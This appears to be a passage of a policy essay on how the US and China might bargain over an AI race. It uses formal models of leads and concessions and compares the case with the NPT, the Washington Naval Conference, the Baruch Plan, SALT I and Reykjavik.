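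Stafford and Trager show that a bargain to share technology can survive imperfect monitoring by either side. A follower that secretly continued its research would have to fund it and would risk losing the technology it was getting from the leader. If the breakthrough was far off, cheating might not be worth it. This is more encouraging than the breakout calculation, in which a follower that cheated lost only its share under the treaty.

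The bargain has a serious weakness, however, because the leader no longer needs the follower's restraint once it reaches the breakthrough. A follower that expected to survive the breakthrough with its independence intact might accept useful technology in return for letting the leader win, but one that feared for its survival, as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, would not stand aside for any amount of civilian technology. The two kinds of leverage therefore suit different beliefs about what the winner could do.

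### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have made a similar bargain before. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries could soon have nuclear weapons. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should bar the nuclear powers from passing weapons technology to anyone else. Many other states objected that this would permanently divide the world into countries with the bomb and countries without it. The objectors included several states that American intelligence had judged in 1958 could build a bomb within a decade.

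The superpowers then revised the text to offer these states something in return. In the final treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Article III requires inspectors not to hamper civilian development. Article IV commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. The treaty also obliges its parties to negotiate on disarmament, but this has given the states without nuclear weapons much less than they hoped for.

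The outcome fits the idea that the gap must be neither too large nor too small. The superpowers had a reason to offer concessions because some other states could have built a bomb fairly soon. Most of those states were far enough from a bomb that help with nuclear power was an attractive alternative. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, although a 2004 United Nations report counted at least 40 with the industry and science to build them at fairly short notice.

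Shared technology doesn't explain all of this, since many states stayed non-nuclear because an ally promised to defend them. The political scientist Dane Swango argues that the United States did not consider itself committed to helping states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it also shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Sharing could also backfire. In 2009, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, although joining the treaty made this less likely. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Most major suppliers then began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements, which made membership more valuable.

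The treaty is a weaker precedent for a deal between the United States and China. The two leading rivals wrote much of it together and kept their own weapons, so it did not settle the contest between them. Many of the states that gave up the bomb depended on one of those rivals for protection, whereas China does not depend on the United States. Civilian AI is also harder to separate from military AI than nuclear power stations are from bombs, so a leader in AI would have more trouble finding technology it could safely share. The closest equivalent might be an agreement in which the two AI powers offered other countries access to civilian AI in return for not building superintelligence.

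### Which side pays

Whether the leader receives or makes a concession depends partly on the size of its lead. In the base case, the leader has an 85% chance of winning and wants 0.1575 more than a freeze would give it. If the two sides had equal chances, an equal split of the gain would give the leader 0.50, which is 0.05 less than it has now. A close follower would then have leverage because it might win. A distant follower would need another way to harm the leader, but it would also have more reason to use it, since it would have little to lose.

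The treaty's terms also matter, because a leader that signs to avoid sabotage has to get rid of whatever the follower fears. Suppose the threat has raised the leader's cost of racing to 0.25, but the treaty removes only half of the extra 0.20. The leader would still bear the other 0.10 after signing, so it would demand at least 0.6075 and would again need a concession, this time of 0.0575. A ban on superintelligence might end the threat completely. A limit on drones probably would not, because the follower would still worry about the leader's research, and so the follower's threats would gain it less in talks about drones.

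A single treaty can also include concessions from both sides. In the technology-sharing example, a leader with an 85% chance of winning expects 75 from a race and 85 from the bargain, while the follower expects 5 from a race and 15 from the bargain. The leader hands over technology worth 15, the follower gives up its 15% chance of winning in return, and both avoid the costs of the race. An American president who signed such a treaty could have trouble defending it at home, because voters would see the technology going to China but not the risk of defeat that the treaty had removed.

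## Whether an AI lead would bring military predominance

In the base case, the leader asks for a concession only if *p*, its chance of winning the race, is above about 0.68. At 0.75 it wants 0.06 more than a freeze would give it, and at 0.95 it wants 0.25 more.

To win, the leader must keep its lead long enough to change the military balance, and the resulting superiority must give it influence over a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose the leader keeps its present 0.55 share of influence if its lead fades, and *p* is the share it expects on average if there is no catastrophe. The table shows the concession it would want.

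| Chance that the lead lasts | If a lasting lead brings a share of 0.70 | If it brings 0.85 | If it brings everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | None | Almost none |
| 60% | None | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 90% | Almost none | 0.13 | 0.26 |

A leader that is 90% sure of staying ahead may still accept a freeze if the follower's nuclear weapons would let the follower keep most of what it has.

### When a head start becomes permanent

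*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, is the most detailed attempt to work out when an AI lead would last. It models a leading and a following economy and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware they have to run it. Copying and catch-up investment tend to close these gaps. But the gaps can also widen, because better AI is worth using more widely, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more chips and data centres.

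When hardware is plentiful, two equations describe the core of the model. If *x* is the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, then

change in *x* = *λ*<sub>x</sub>*x* + *βz*

change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ*<sub>z</sub>*z*.

Each *λ* is the rate at which one gap would grow by itself, and is negative if copying shrinks that gap. *β* measures how much the AI improves with wider use, and *ρ* measures how much its use widens as it improves. If both *λ* terms are negative, the gaps keep growing only when *βρ* is greater than *λ*<sub>x</sub>*λ*<sub>z</sub>. For example, if each gap would halve in about five years by itself, both *λ* terms are about −0.14, and the leader pulls away if *β* and *ρ* are each above 0.14.

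The gaps can also grow in two other ways. If better AI directly speeds up AI research, *λ*<sub>x</sub> is positive and a gap in quality leads to a larger one, as in an intelligence explosion. If hardware is scarce, a richer leader can keep buying more of it than the follower can afford.

Sytsma ran the model with thousands of randomly chosen settings. These are the results after 20 years when investment responds quickly to new opportunities.

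| Length of head start | Gaps close | Gaps grow, but less than a hundredfold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A six-month head start, slightly less than the usual estimate of the American lead, produced a hundredfold gap in over half the runs. But these percentages depend on the values Sytsma chose for *λ*<sub>x</sub>, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew the values evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, which meant that more than three-fifths of the runs assumed from the start that AI research feeds itself, as did 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. In the runs where the gaps grew more slowly, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, which would hardly make it predominant.

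The case for a lasting lead therefore depends mostly on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, and the evidence on that is thin. To set the top of the range, Sytsma started from an estimate that six months of software progress improves AI as much as doubling its computing power. He assumed that automating the research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of the improvement would matter to the wider economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. Only the starting estimate is close to a measurement. He describes *β* and *ρ* as having no empirical precedent. In June 2026, according to Ferguson, Anthropic expressed concern that its models might be approaching unmanageable levels of self-improvement. That is a developer's view of its own products, but Anthropic can see more of this process than outsiders can.

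The model also assumes that AI can replace people in any job and stays under control. It leaves out alliances and lets the gap between leader and follower grow without limit. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster as the gap widened, the gap would eventually stop growing, though it would still be very large.

He also simulated attempts to stop the leader once its income was five times the follower's. A medium-strength campaign to restrict its chips, supplies and expansion prevented a hundredfold gap in about two-thirds of the runs when research did not feed itself, but in only 6% when it did. If research does feed itself, a follower that waits until the lead is obvious will have waited too long, while one that bargains earlier has to offer concessions based on a forecast.

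Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer state could turn its wealth into military power and coerce a poorer one, because that also depends on institutions, deterrence and political choices.

### Close behind in models, far ahead in drones

The American lead in AI models looks short. The estimates of six and seven months mentioned earlier are rough. Ferguson went further in June 2026, writing that China's AI industry is "approaching parity" with America's, but he gave no measurement.

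The spread of technology also weakens the leader's advantage. Ferguson points out that the company Hugging Face hosts thousands of AI models and datasets from many countries, which anyone can download. Drone designs and 3D printers are also widely available. A follower can start with these and focus on developing what is missing.

The United States is behind in drone manufacturing. Ferguson reports that Chinese companies are expected to make 8 to 15 million drones in 2026. Ukraine expects to make 10 million. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise American military production to 300,000 by 2027, a number Ukraine makes in 15 to 30 days. The comparison with China is loose, because the Chinese figure appears to come from statistics about DJI, which sells mainly to civilians. But China could convert some of its many drone factories to military production, and Ferguson thinks it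 also leads in software for controlling swarms.

Numbers may matter more than quality. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 cheap, simple drones defeat a smaller force of better ones. The mathematics behind the analysis dates from the First World War. In its best-known form, a force's strength is the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number, so a side with a third as many drones would need each one to be nine times as good. The formula assumes that every drone can reach every enemy drone, which would often be untrue in a war across the Pacific.

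The MIT Security Studies Program's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* lists four contests that RAND's team says AI could change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. A lead in AI models should help more in the last three, where a state depends less on its factories.

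Ferguson thinks non-nuclear military power will depend on drone factories, AI, training data from combat, and the political and organisational ability to use them. He calls China the most obvious beneficiary, though it has not fought a war since 1979 and has little combat data. The United States has better AI and more experience, but its arms industry is built around a few very expensive crewed weapons. He thinks this is why it lost the war with Iran that began in early 2026. Others may judge the war differently, but it shows that having the best AI models does not guarantee a quick victory, even over a much weaker state.

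If Ferguson is right, the United States may lead in AI models and still have a *p* well below 0.85. China could even count as the leader in a treaty on drones. Automation could help the United States close the gap, but slowly. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expects the most important military effects of AI to come from making a country's arms industry far more efficient. He thinks this will depend on thousands of small decisions by people and organisations with conflicting interests, so the country with the best AI may not be the one that achieves these gains.

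### Whether AI could expose a nuclear arsenal

A leader could gain almost everything if its AI let it destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. Pimpale (2026), a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that this could become realistic by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to destroy every missile silo, submarine and mobile launcher, prevent the victim from launching on warning, and shoot down any missiles that were still launched. Its leaders would also have to overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks the military tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth by doing the work of engineers and administrators.

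Satellites with radar could look for the faint wakes of submarines, and others with lasers could see up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The same radar would find mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any remaining missiles. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce the death toll from tens of millions to tens of thousands and weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons. The United States already plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028 and is pursuing interceptors in space.

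Pimpale's evidence on costs supports a smaller fall than he predicts. At two American rocket companies, research and development takes 28% to 48% of spending, and administration another 21% or 22%. If AI did all this work for free, costs would fall by roughly half to two-thirds. To bring them down to a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of building and launching the rockets. Pimpale thinks AI could remove some of that cost, because expensive parts often contain little expensive material. For example, a device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

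Even a tenfold fall in the interceptor's price might not be enough. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defence loses a spending contest. A tenfold fall would only make the two prices equal. Pimpale goes on to imagine an interceptor that costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold fall.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace think submarines will remain very hard to find. Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that seawater blocks almost all radar and that the ocean covers tens of millions of square miles. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor, but the follower could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, or keep its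 own submarines close to home. The United States was good at tracking Soviet submarines for parts of the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, yet the Soviet Union did not give in on anything vital, although it still had its land-based missiles.

The attacker has to destroy every target at once. Suppose there are 6 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and it has a 99% chance of destroying each, independently. Its chance of destroying all of them is only about 34%, rising to about 90% if the chance against each is 99.9%. At 99%, about one target would survive on average, and Pimpale could reply that missile defences might cope with it. But a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Real failures would also not be independent, since one software error could spoil the whole attack.

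Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so a leader would have little reason to trust any estimate of its success, even one from a superintelligence. To avoid depending on missiles, the follower could smuggle small nuclear weapons into the attacker's cities in advance or hide them on the seabed. Fearon also relays a suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai. These measures would be dangerous, but they would keep retaliation possible.

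The two sides of this dispute differ mainly about how fast technology will advance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that technology has always advanced slowly enough for rivals to repair their deterrents, but that automated military research could put the United States years or even centuries ahead before they could respond. Lalwani accepts that very fast progress could change the calculation. The nuclear question is therefore linked to the economic one. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the lead is more likely to last and the follower has less time for countermeasures, so *p* could be high. If progress is slower, the follower can probably protect its deterrent.

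### What predominance is worth if deterrence holds

A leading power that cannot disarm its rival may still win any conventional war, but how much influence this would bring depends on what nuclear weapons protect. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but is quite secure against invasion because of its nuclear weapons. America's huge superiority has not noticeably helped it make North Korea stop developing them. Winter-Levy makes a similar point about Russia, whose economy he puts at about a fifteenth the size of America's.

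Fearon compares a serious conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win even if it is weaker on the battlefield. This limits what a predominant United States could gain over Taiwan, because Beijing probably cares about the island at least as much as Washington does. The leader would do better on matters the follower considers less important.

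Fearon also guesses that once both sides have advanced AI, the technology will favour the defender, because attacking forces have to cross open ground under much more accurate fire. If so, the United States would find it easier to protect its present position in Asia than to gain more, and a freeze would also protect much of that position. This makes the first table's column for a share of 0.70 more plausible. In that column, the leader wants almost no concession however sure it is of its lead.

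The argument is weaker if predominance lets the leader shape the world economy, or draw the follower's partners away, without threatening anything the follower would fight a nuclear war over. North Korea has kept its government and its weapons, but it has very little influence over anything else. China would not consider a position like North Korea's a good outcome, and an American government might consider leaving China in that position a large gain.

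### How uncertainty changes the price

Uncertainty about *p* does not by itself make the leader easier to satisfy. If the leader cares only about average outcomes and thinks *p* is equally likely to be 0.70 or 1.00, it behaves as if *p* were 0.85. For a cautious leader with the square-root preferences described earlier, an 85% chance of everything is worth only as much as a certain share of 0.72 (0.85 squared). Such a leader asks for a concession only if *p* is above about 0.89, compared with 0.68 for a leader that is indifferent to risk.

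Caution matters less if the leader expects a moderate but fairly certain gain. Suppose it is sure that the race will bring it a share of exactly 0.85 unless the race ends in catastrophe. With the same square-root preferences, it would want at least 0.60 from a treaty, which is 0.05 more than it would get from the freeze. The nuclear dispute therefore also affects how much caution matters. A leader hoping to disarm its rival is gambling, while one hoping for steady conventional superiority may feel that a treaty would make it give up a nearly certain gain.

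The engineer Eric Drexler makes a related argument without the mathematics in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*. He thinks no competitor can confidently predict how fast AI will advance, what new weapons its rivals will develop, or how a war would go with adaptive AI on both sides, so he calls strategies that depend on winning everything "exceptionally risky". He also thinks they are less necessary, because AI could produce so much wealth that a secure share of it would be better than a gamble on dominance. The square root expresses the same idea, that a state gains less from having everything once it already has a lot.

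Some governments would draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. A state that cannot predict its rival's weapons may want the biggest possible lead as insurance. Drexler answers that the two sides could build defences together and verify each other's forces, so neither would need that insurance. This requires technology and institutions that do not exist yet.

The timing he proposes could also make a treaty harder to reach. He wants governments to plan for a late change of course, when the risks have become too obvious to ignore, rather than abandon competition now. But he also admits that a competitor might become confident of winning late in the race, if at all. By then a leader could know that it was well ahead, so it would have less uncertainty to fear and more reason to demand large concessions.

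### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Uncertainty can also lead the two governments to estimate *p* differently. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 0.85 and the follower puts the leader's chance at 0.50, with everything else as in the base case and neither side averse to risk. The leader wants a share of at least 0.7075, but the follower will let it have no more than 0.625, so no treaty can satisfy both. If they shared either estimate, some treaty would leave both better off than the race.

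In the base case, a deal is possible if the leader's estimate exceeds the follower's by no more than about 26 percentage points. If both sides put the chance of catastrophe at 20% rather than 5%, that limit rises to about 87 points. Caution also makes a deal easier. With square-root preferences on both sides, a leader whose estimate is 0.85 would accept a balance of 0.50, and a follower whose estimate is 0.50 would concede up to 0.86. The present balance of 0.55 lies inside that range, so they could agree on a plain freeze.

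Washington and Beijing are quite likely to disagree widely about who would win an AI-driven military build-up, because each has real strengths. An American official who looks at the best AI models and the data centres behind them may well think the United States will win. A Chinese official who looks at China's drone factories and downloadable models can reasonably think the odds are even.

Some evidence could bring the two sides' estimates closer together because both can see it. If Chinese companies keep matching American models within a few months, even after AI has taken over most research, both governments should lower *p*, but they should raise it if the delay grows to a year or more. Drone production is also fairly visible. If American industry passed its target of 300,000 drones and then multiplied its output several times, that would rebut much of Ferguson's criticism, while missing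 the target would confirm it. The price of interceptors relative to missiles would be a good test of Pimpale's forecast.

Sytsma recommends watching how fast economies adopt AI, how much they invest in hardware, and how much using AI improves the next models. Governments can follow the first two from public figures. Only the third would show whether *β* is large enough for a lead to grow, and it is mostly visible inside AI companies.

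Secret capabilities are harder to use as evidence, since revealing them would help the follower counter them. There would also be no single clear event to announce. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that superintelligence will have no equivalent of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, which the United States discovered from radioactive debris caught in paper filters on its aircraft. It argues that neither side may know when AI has begun to improve itself or crossed an important threshold.

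The follower's preparations would reveal something about what it believes. If China began building many more mobile launchers, or relied more on launching its missiles on warning, it would probably have started to worry about its deterrent. An American negotiator might infer that China had raised its estimate of *p* and would now concede more. But the new launchers would also make a disarming strike harder, so the United States should lower its own estimate.

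## What leading powers received in past arms-control bargains

Nobody can measure *p* for an AI race in advance, but past negotiations show what leading powers asked for and got when they held or expected an advantage in weapons. The United States held or expected such an advantage in battleships in 1921, in atomic bombs in 1946, in missiles and missile defences during the talks that ended in 1972, and in a planned space-based defence in 1986.

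### The Washington Naval Conference

In 1921 Britain still had the world's strongest navy, but the United States could expect to overtake it. Navies measured their strength in capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), and American yards were building 15 new ones. According to the U.S. Navy, President Wilson's 1919 proposal would have added more than 50 first-line ships and taken the American fleet past Britain's. The other naval powers could hardly afford to keep up. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* reports that the British economy shrank by 9.7% in 1921, and that Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold in six years, to almost a third of government spending. Wilson's successor, Warren Harding, told a friendly journalist that he would talk sweetly to the other powers at first, but "if it's a race, then the United States is going to go to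 it".

Congress was less keen, and voted overwhelmingly for a resolution by Senator William Borah that urged Harding to negotiate naval cuts with Britain and Japan. Its later record suggests that this reluctance was real. According to a U.S. Senate document, the Senate eventually passed a bill to build the navy up to the strength the treaties permitted, but the House took no action. A leader whose legislature may not fund a build-up has a weaker bargaining position than its shipbuilding capacity suggests. Suppose the leader in the base case has an 85% chance of winning if its legislature funds the race, and keeps its present share if the legislature does not. With the other risks and costs unchanged, the leader needs no concession to prefer a treaty once the chance of funding falls below about 45%.

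In *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921), US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships. The United States would scrap all 15 of its unfinished ships, on which it had already spent over $330 million, if Britain and Japan also made deep cuts. Hughes wanted the limits to reflect each navy's existing strength, and he included the work already done on unfinished ships. This gave the United States credit for some of the advantage it was still building. A freeze on AI would raise a similar question about how to count half-built data centres.

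The treaty that followed, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set long-term limits on capital ships of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 tons for Japan, a ratio of 5:5:3. The ships each country could keep at first left Britain about 16% ahead of the United States, but the limits on replacements would bring the two navies to the same size. The United States thus got equality with Britain without paying for a naval race, which a plain freeze would not have given it.

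Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. Costlow (2022), an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy, quotes the advice that naval leaders in Tokyo sent to their chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō. They considered 70% essential, but they also thought that Japan obviously could not compete with the United States in numbers and that a failed conference would lead to an even more intense naval race. Katō himself saw an advantage in holding the Americans to a fixed ratio, since they could otherwise build far more.

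He still asked for something in return. The three powers agreed not to build new fortifications or enlarge naval bases on many of their Pacific islands. Hawaii was exempt, but Guam and the Philippines were not, so an American fleet sailing towards Japan would have no strong base near its destination. Hughes accepted because he believed that Congress would never pay for major bases there in peacetime, so he was giving up something he did not expect to have, though it was worth a great deal to Japan. According to a 2010 article from the U.S. Naval Institute, American code-breakers were reading Japanese cables, which confirmed press reports of what Japan would need to accept 60%.

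Beyond tonnage, the United States gained an end to the alliance that Britain and Japan had formed in 1902. According to EBSCO, there was a danger that a conflict in the Far East might draw the United States into a war with both countries. The United States objected to continuing the alliance, 1914-1918-online reports, and the conference replaced it with a pact in which the United States, Britain, Japan and France promised to respect one another's Pacific possessions. A separate treaty reaffirmed the American policy of equal access to trade with China.

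Some Americans thought the United States had conceded too much. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) argued that the limit on bases meant "virtually complete disarmament by the United States in the Far East". It estimated that Japan could take Guam and most of the Philippines within about two weeks, and that the United States would then need about three years to win back a base in the region. Guam's distance from Hawaii, 3,300 miles, supports this view. But the argument compares the treaty with a fortified Guam, which was never the alternative if Hughes was right about Congress.

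The treaty held up well for about five years, while competition moved to ships it did not limit. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and Japan built heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships. Hughes had not proposed limits on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial ones. Japan also resented the ratio. Costlow reports that most historians think Japan gained the most from the conference, yet one of its admirals wept and swore revenge when it accepted the 60% ratio. In January 1936 Japan walked out of the talks on renewing the limits. A country behind in AI might likewise get good terms, but its public might care only about the number that marks it as inferior.

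Costlow thinks the treaty also helped cause the war in the Pacific by encouraging Britain and the United States to hold back after Japan had become a threat. The United States failed to build even the ships the treaty allowed. This supports Costlow's argument only in part, because it also suggests that Congress might have held back without a treaty.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, its representative in talks at the United Nations, offered to give them up. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with uranium mining, and would license and inspect the rest. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its nuclear knowledge. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent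 member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment.

The leader wanted this order of events in return. The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had its weapons. If the arrangement later collapsed, American scientists would know how to build a bomb and Soviet scientists might not. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months after the ban took effect, and work out controls separately. The United States would have lost its main counterweight to the larger Soviet army in Europe in exchange for a promise it could not check.

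Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union gave way. At the end of the year, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

The two sides probably also disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last, and disagreement that wide can rule out any treaty, however good the inspections. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb. Two leading American science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that a rival could catch up in three or four. Soviet leaders had good reason to be optimistic. Their spies had obtained the design of the plutonium bomb, and Stalin ordered a crash programme in August 1945 that tested a copy four years later.

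The monopoly was also worth less than it looked. In the middle of 1946 the United States had only about nine bombs, was sending its wartime army home, and was reluctant to exploit its advantage. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls the Truman administration's restraint striking. He adds that the Soviet Union did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces. This is a problem for the argument about concessions, which implies that a follower will make concessions to get a treaty while it is behind, because a follower that is confident of catching up would rather wait.

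### The ABM Treaty and SALT I

When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced their two agreements in May 1972, the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, but the United States led in two technologies. Its missile defences were more advanced, and it had begun to deploy missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target. The Soviet Union had not yet tested such a missile in flight.

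In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the United States gave up most of its prospects in missile defence. The treaty allowed each side two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, and the two governments later reduced this to one site. The US lead again depended on a programme with weak political support. The Nixon administration's system had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. The United States finished its one permitted site but shut it down within months, in 1976. In return for limiting a system that Congress might have killed anyway, Nixon got the Soviet Union to accept limits on offensive missiles, which Moscow had wanted to leave for later.

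Those limits were in a five-year Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers. The freeze restrained the Soviet Union, which was adding launchers quickly, while the United States had stopped adding them in the late 1960s and had no plans to build more during the five years. The terms looked unfavourable to the Americans because the Soviet Union could keep 1,618 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, against 1,054 for the United States, and could also have more missiles on submarines.

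The agreement also set no limit on how many warheads each missile could carry. The United States was putting new missiles in 550 silos and 496 submarine launch tubes. With three warheads on each land-based missile and about ten on each submarine missile, those 1,046 launchers could carry some 6,600 warheads. The two sides had discussed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970, but each proposed a version that favored itself. The American version would have prohibited flight tests, which the United States had already carried out and the Soviet Union had not, and it required on-site inspections that Moscow was sure to reject. The Soviet version allowed tests but prohibited production, which would have let the Soviet Union catch up in knowledge while the Americans stopped building.

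The exemption worked as a concession because it left the United States better off than a freeze on warheads would have. An exemption would also work in the model's base case, where racing would gain the leader 0.30 in influence before dangers and costs. If a treaty ended the race but let the leader keep a little over half of that gain through exempt weapons, the leader would need no other concession to prefer the treaty, provided those weapons added no danger or cost of their own. We cannot be sure that anyone meant the original exemption as a concession, though, since the American armed forces wanted the new warheads and counting warheads inside a missile was hard without inspectors.

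The United States had insisted on keeping its lead in multiple warheads, but lost it within a few years. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973 and put them on larger missiles that could carry more of them. Henry Kissinger, who had led the negotiations for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such weapons would be like. Both sides ended up with more warheads aimed at them, and by the end of the decade American strategists feared that the Soviet warheads could destroy their land-based missiles in a first strike.

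### Reykjavik and the 1987 treaty

The closest parallel to an AI lead is the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), because the advantage was only a forecast. President Reagan announced this research programme in March 1983, hoping it would lead to a partly space-based shield against ballistic missiles. Soviet planners worried that even an imperfect shield might stop the few missiles they would have left after an American first strike.

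When Mikhail Gorbachev met Ronald Reagan in Reykjavik in October 1986, he proposed that both sides halve their long-range nuclear weapons in five years and remove all their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. By the second afternoon, the two leaders were discussing eliminating nuclear weapons altogether. In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and to keep any testing of space-based defences inside the laboratory. Reagan was willing to wait ten years before deploying such defences, but he would not accept the laboratory restriction, and the talks ended without a deal.

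Reagan's own arguments suggest that he put SDI ahead of even these cuts because he wanted safety from missiles more than superiority. He told Gorbachev that a shield would be insurance against cheating, like the gas masks that soldiers kept after governments had banned poison gas, and he offered to share it. Gorbachev replied that the United States would not even share its milking machines. If Reagan meant what he said, a promise to destroy missiles could not fully replace a defence against them. Others in Washington saw the programme as a way to strain the Soviet economy, and an agreement would have taken that away.

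SDI was worth less than either leader seemed to think. Congress had been cutting the programme's budget requests, and in 1987 it barred tests that went beyond the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, so Reagan did not get all the freedom to test that he had refused to give up. A panel of the American Physical Society concluded that year that scientists would need a decade or more of research just to find out whether lasers and particle beams could work as missile defences. The United States ended the programme in 1993 without building a shield.

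Reagan refused to limit the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) but still got a smaller treaty. In February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting on SDI limits as a condition for a deal on intermediate-range missiles, and in December the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Under it, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846. The Soviet Union also accepted inspections for these missiles before it accepted them for long-range missiles, where, as Baker points out, the stakes were higher.

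Costlow observes that Reagan's approach to arms control changed little between 1983 and 1987, while Soviet politics changed dramatically under Gorbachev, so this outcome does not prove that holding out works. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, was also arguing in Moscow that SDI would never stop a determined attacker and should not hold up other agreements. If Soviet leaders had come to agree with him, they had in effect lowered their estimate of *p*, which would have given them less reason to delay the missile treaty but also less reason to make concessions for limits on SDI. By holding out, the United States may have got a modest treaty on excellent terms but missed the time when it could have won the largest concessions for limiting its unbuilt shield.

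### What the leaders were paid

The table compares the terms, as far as the motives behind them allow.

| Negotiation | What the United States could expect without a deal | What it was offered or received | What it gave up or refused to give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1921–22 | The largest navy, if Congress paid | Equality with Britain, a 5:3 ratio over Japan, the end of their alliance | Most of its new capital ships and the right to fortify Guam and the Philippines |
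| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A nuclear monopoly for 3 to 20 years | A ban on the bomb without prior controls | Refused to give up its bombs before controls were working |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Better missile defences, if Congress paid, and a lead in multiple warheads | A halt to the growth in Soviet launchers and no limit on warheads | Most missile defences |
| Reykjavik, 1986 | A missile shield, if it worked | Deep cuts in nuclear weapons | Refused to keep SDI testing in the laboratory |

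In both cases where the United States signed, it received more than a plain freeze would have given it. The gains came from the end of an alliance, an exemption for multiple warheads, which were then a new technology, and a favourable way of counting existing forces. Very little came from a larger quota of the weapons in question. A follower may find such terms easier to accept because they are less visible. They can also weaken the treaty, as the exemption for multiple warheads did.

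The American lead was worth less than it appeared in all four cases. Hughes knew that Congress was reluctant and gave up things he did not expect to get, and Nixon's negotiators could see how narrowly their missile defence had survived. Baruch and Reagan treated their advantages as solid, and neither reached a deal. This fits the idea that a leading power asks for less when it sees the limits of its own position, although two successes and two failures are limited evidence.

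An American president might feel less constrained in AI, because private companies do not need Congress to fund each data centre. But other obstacles could have a similar effect. Niall Ferguson reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 data-centre projects in 2025, worth $156 billion, and that about three-quarters of Americans want AI regulated. He adds that the federal government has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, which he considers a reason to avoid an arms race with anyone. Ferguson also argues from the Soviet case that China needs to negotiate now, because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But Beijing may reason as Moscow did and wait until it has caught up.

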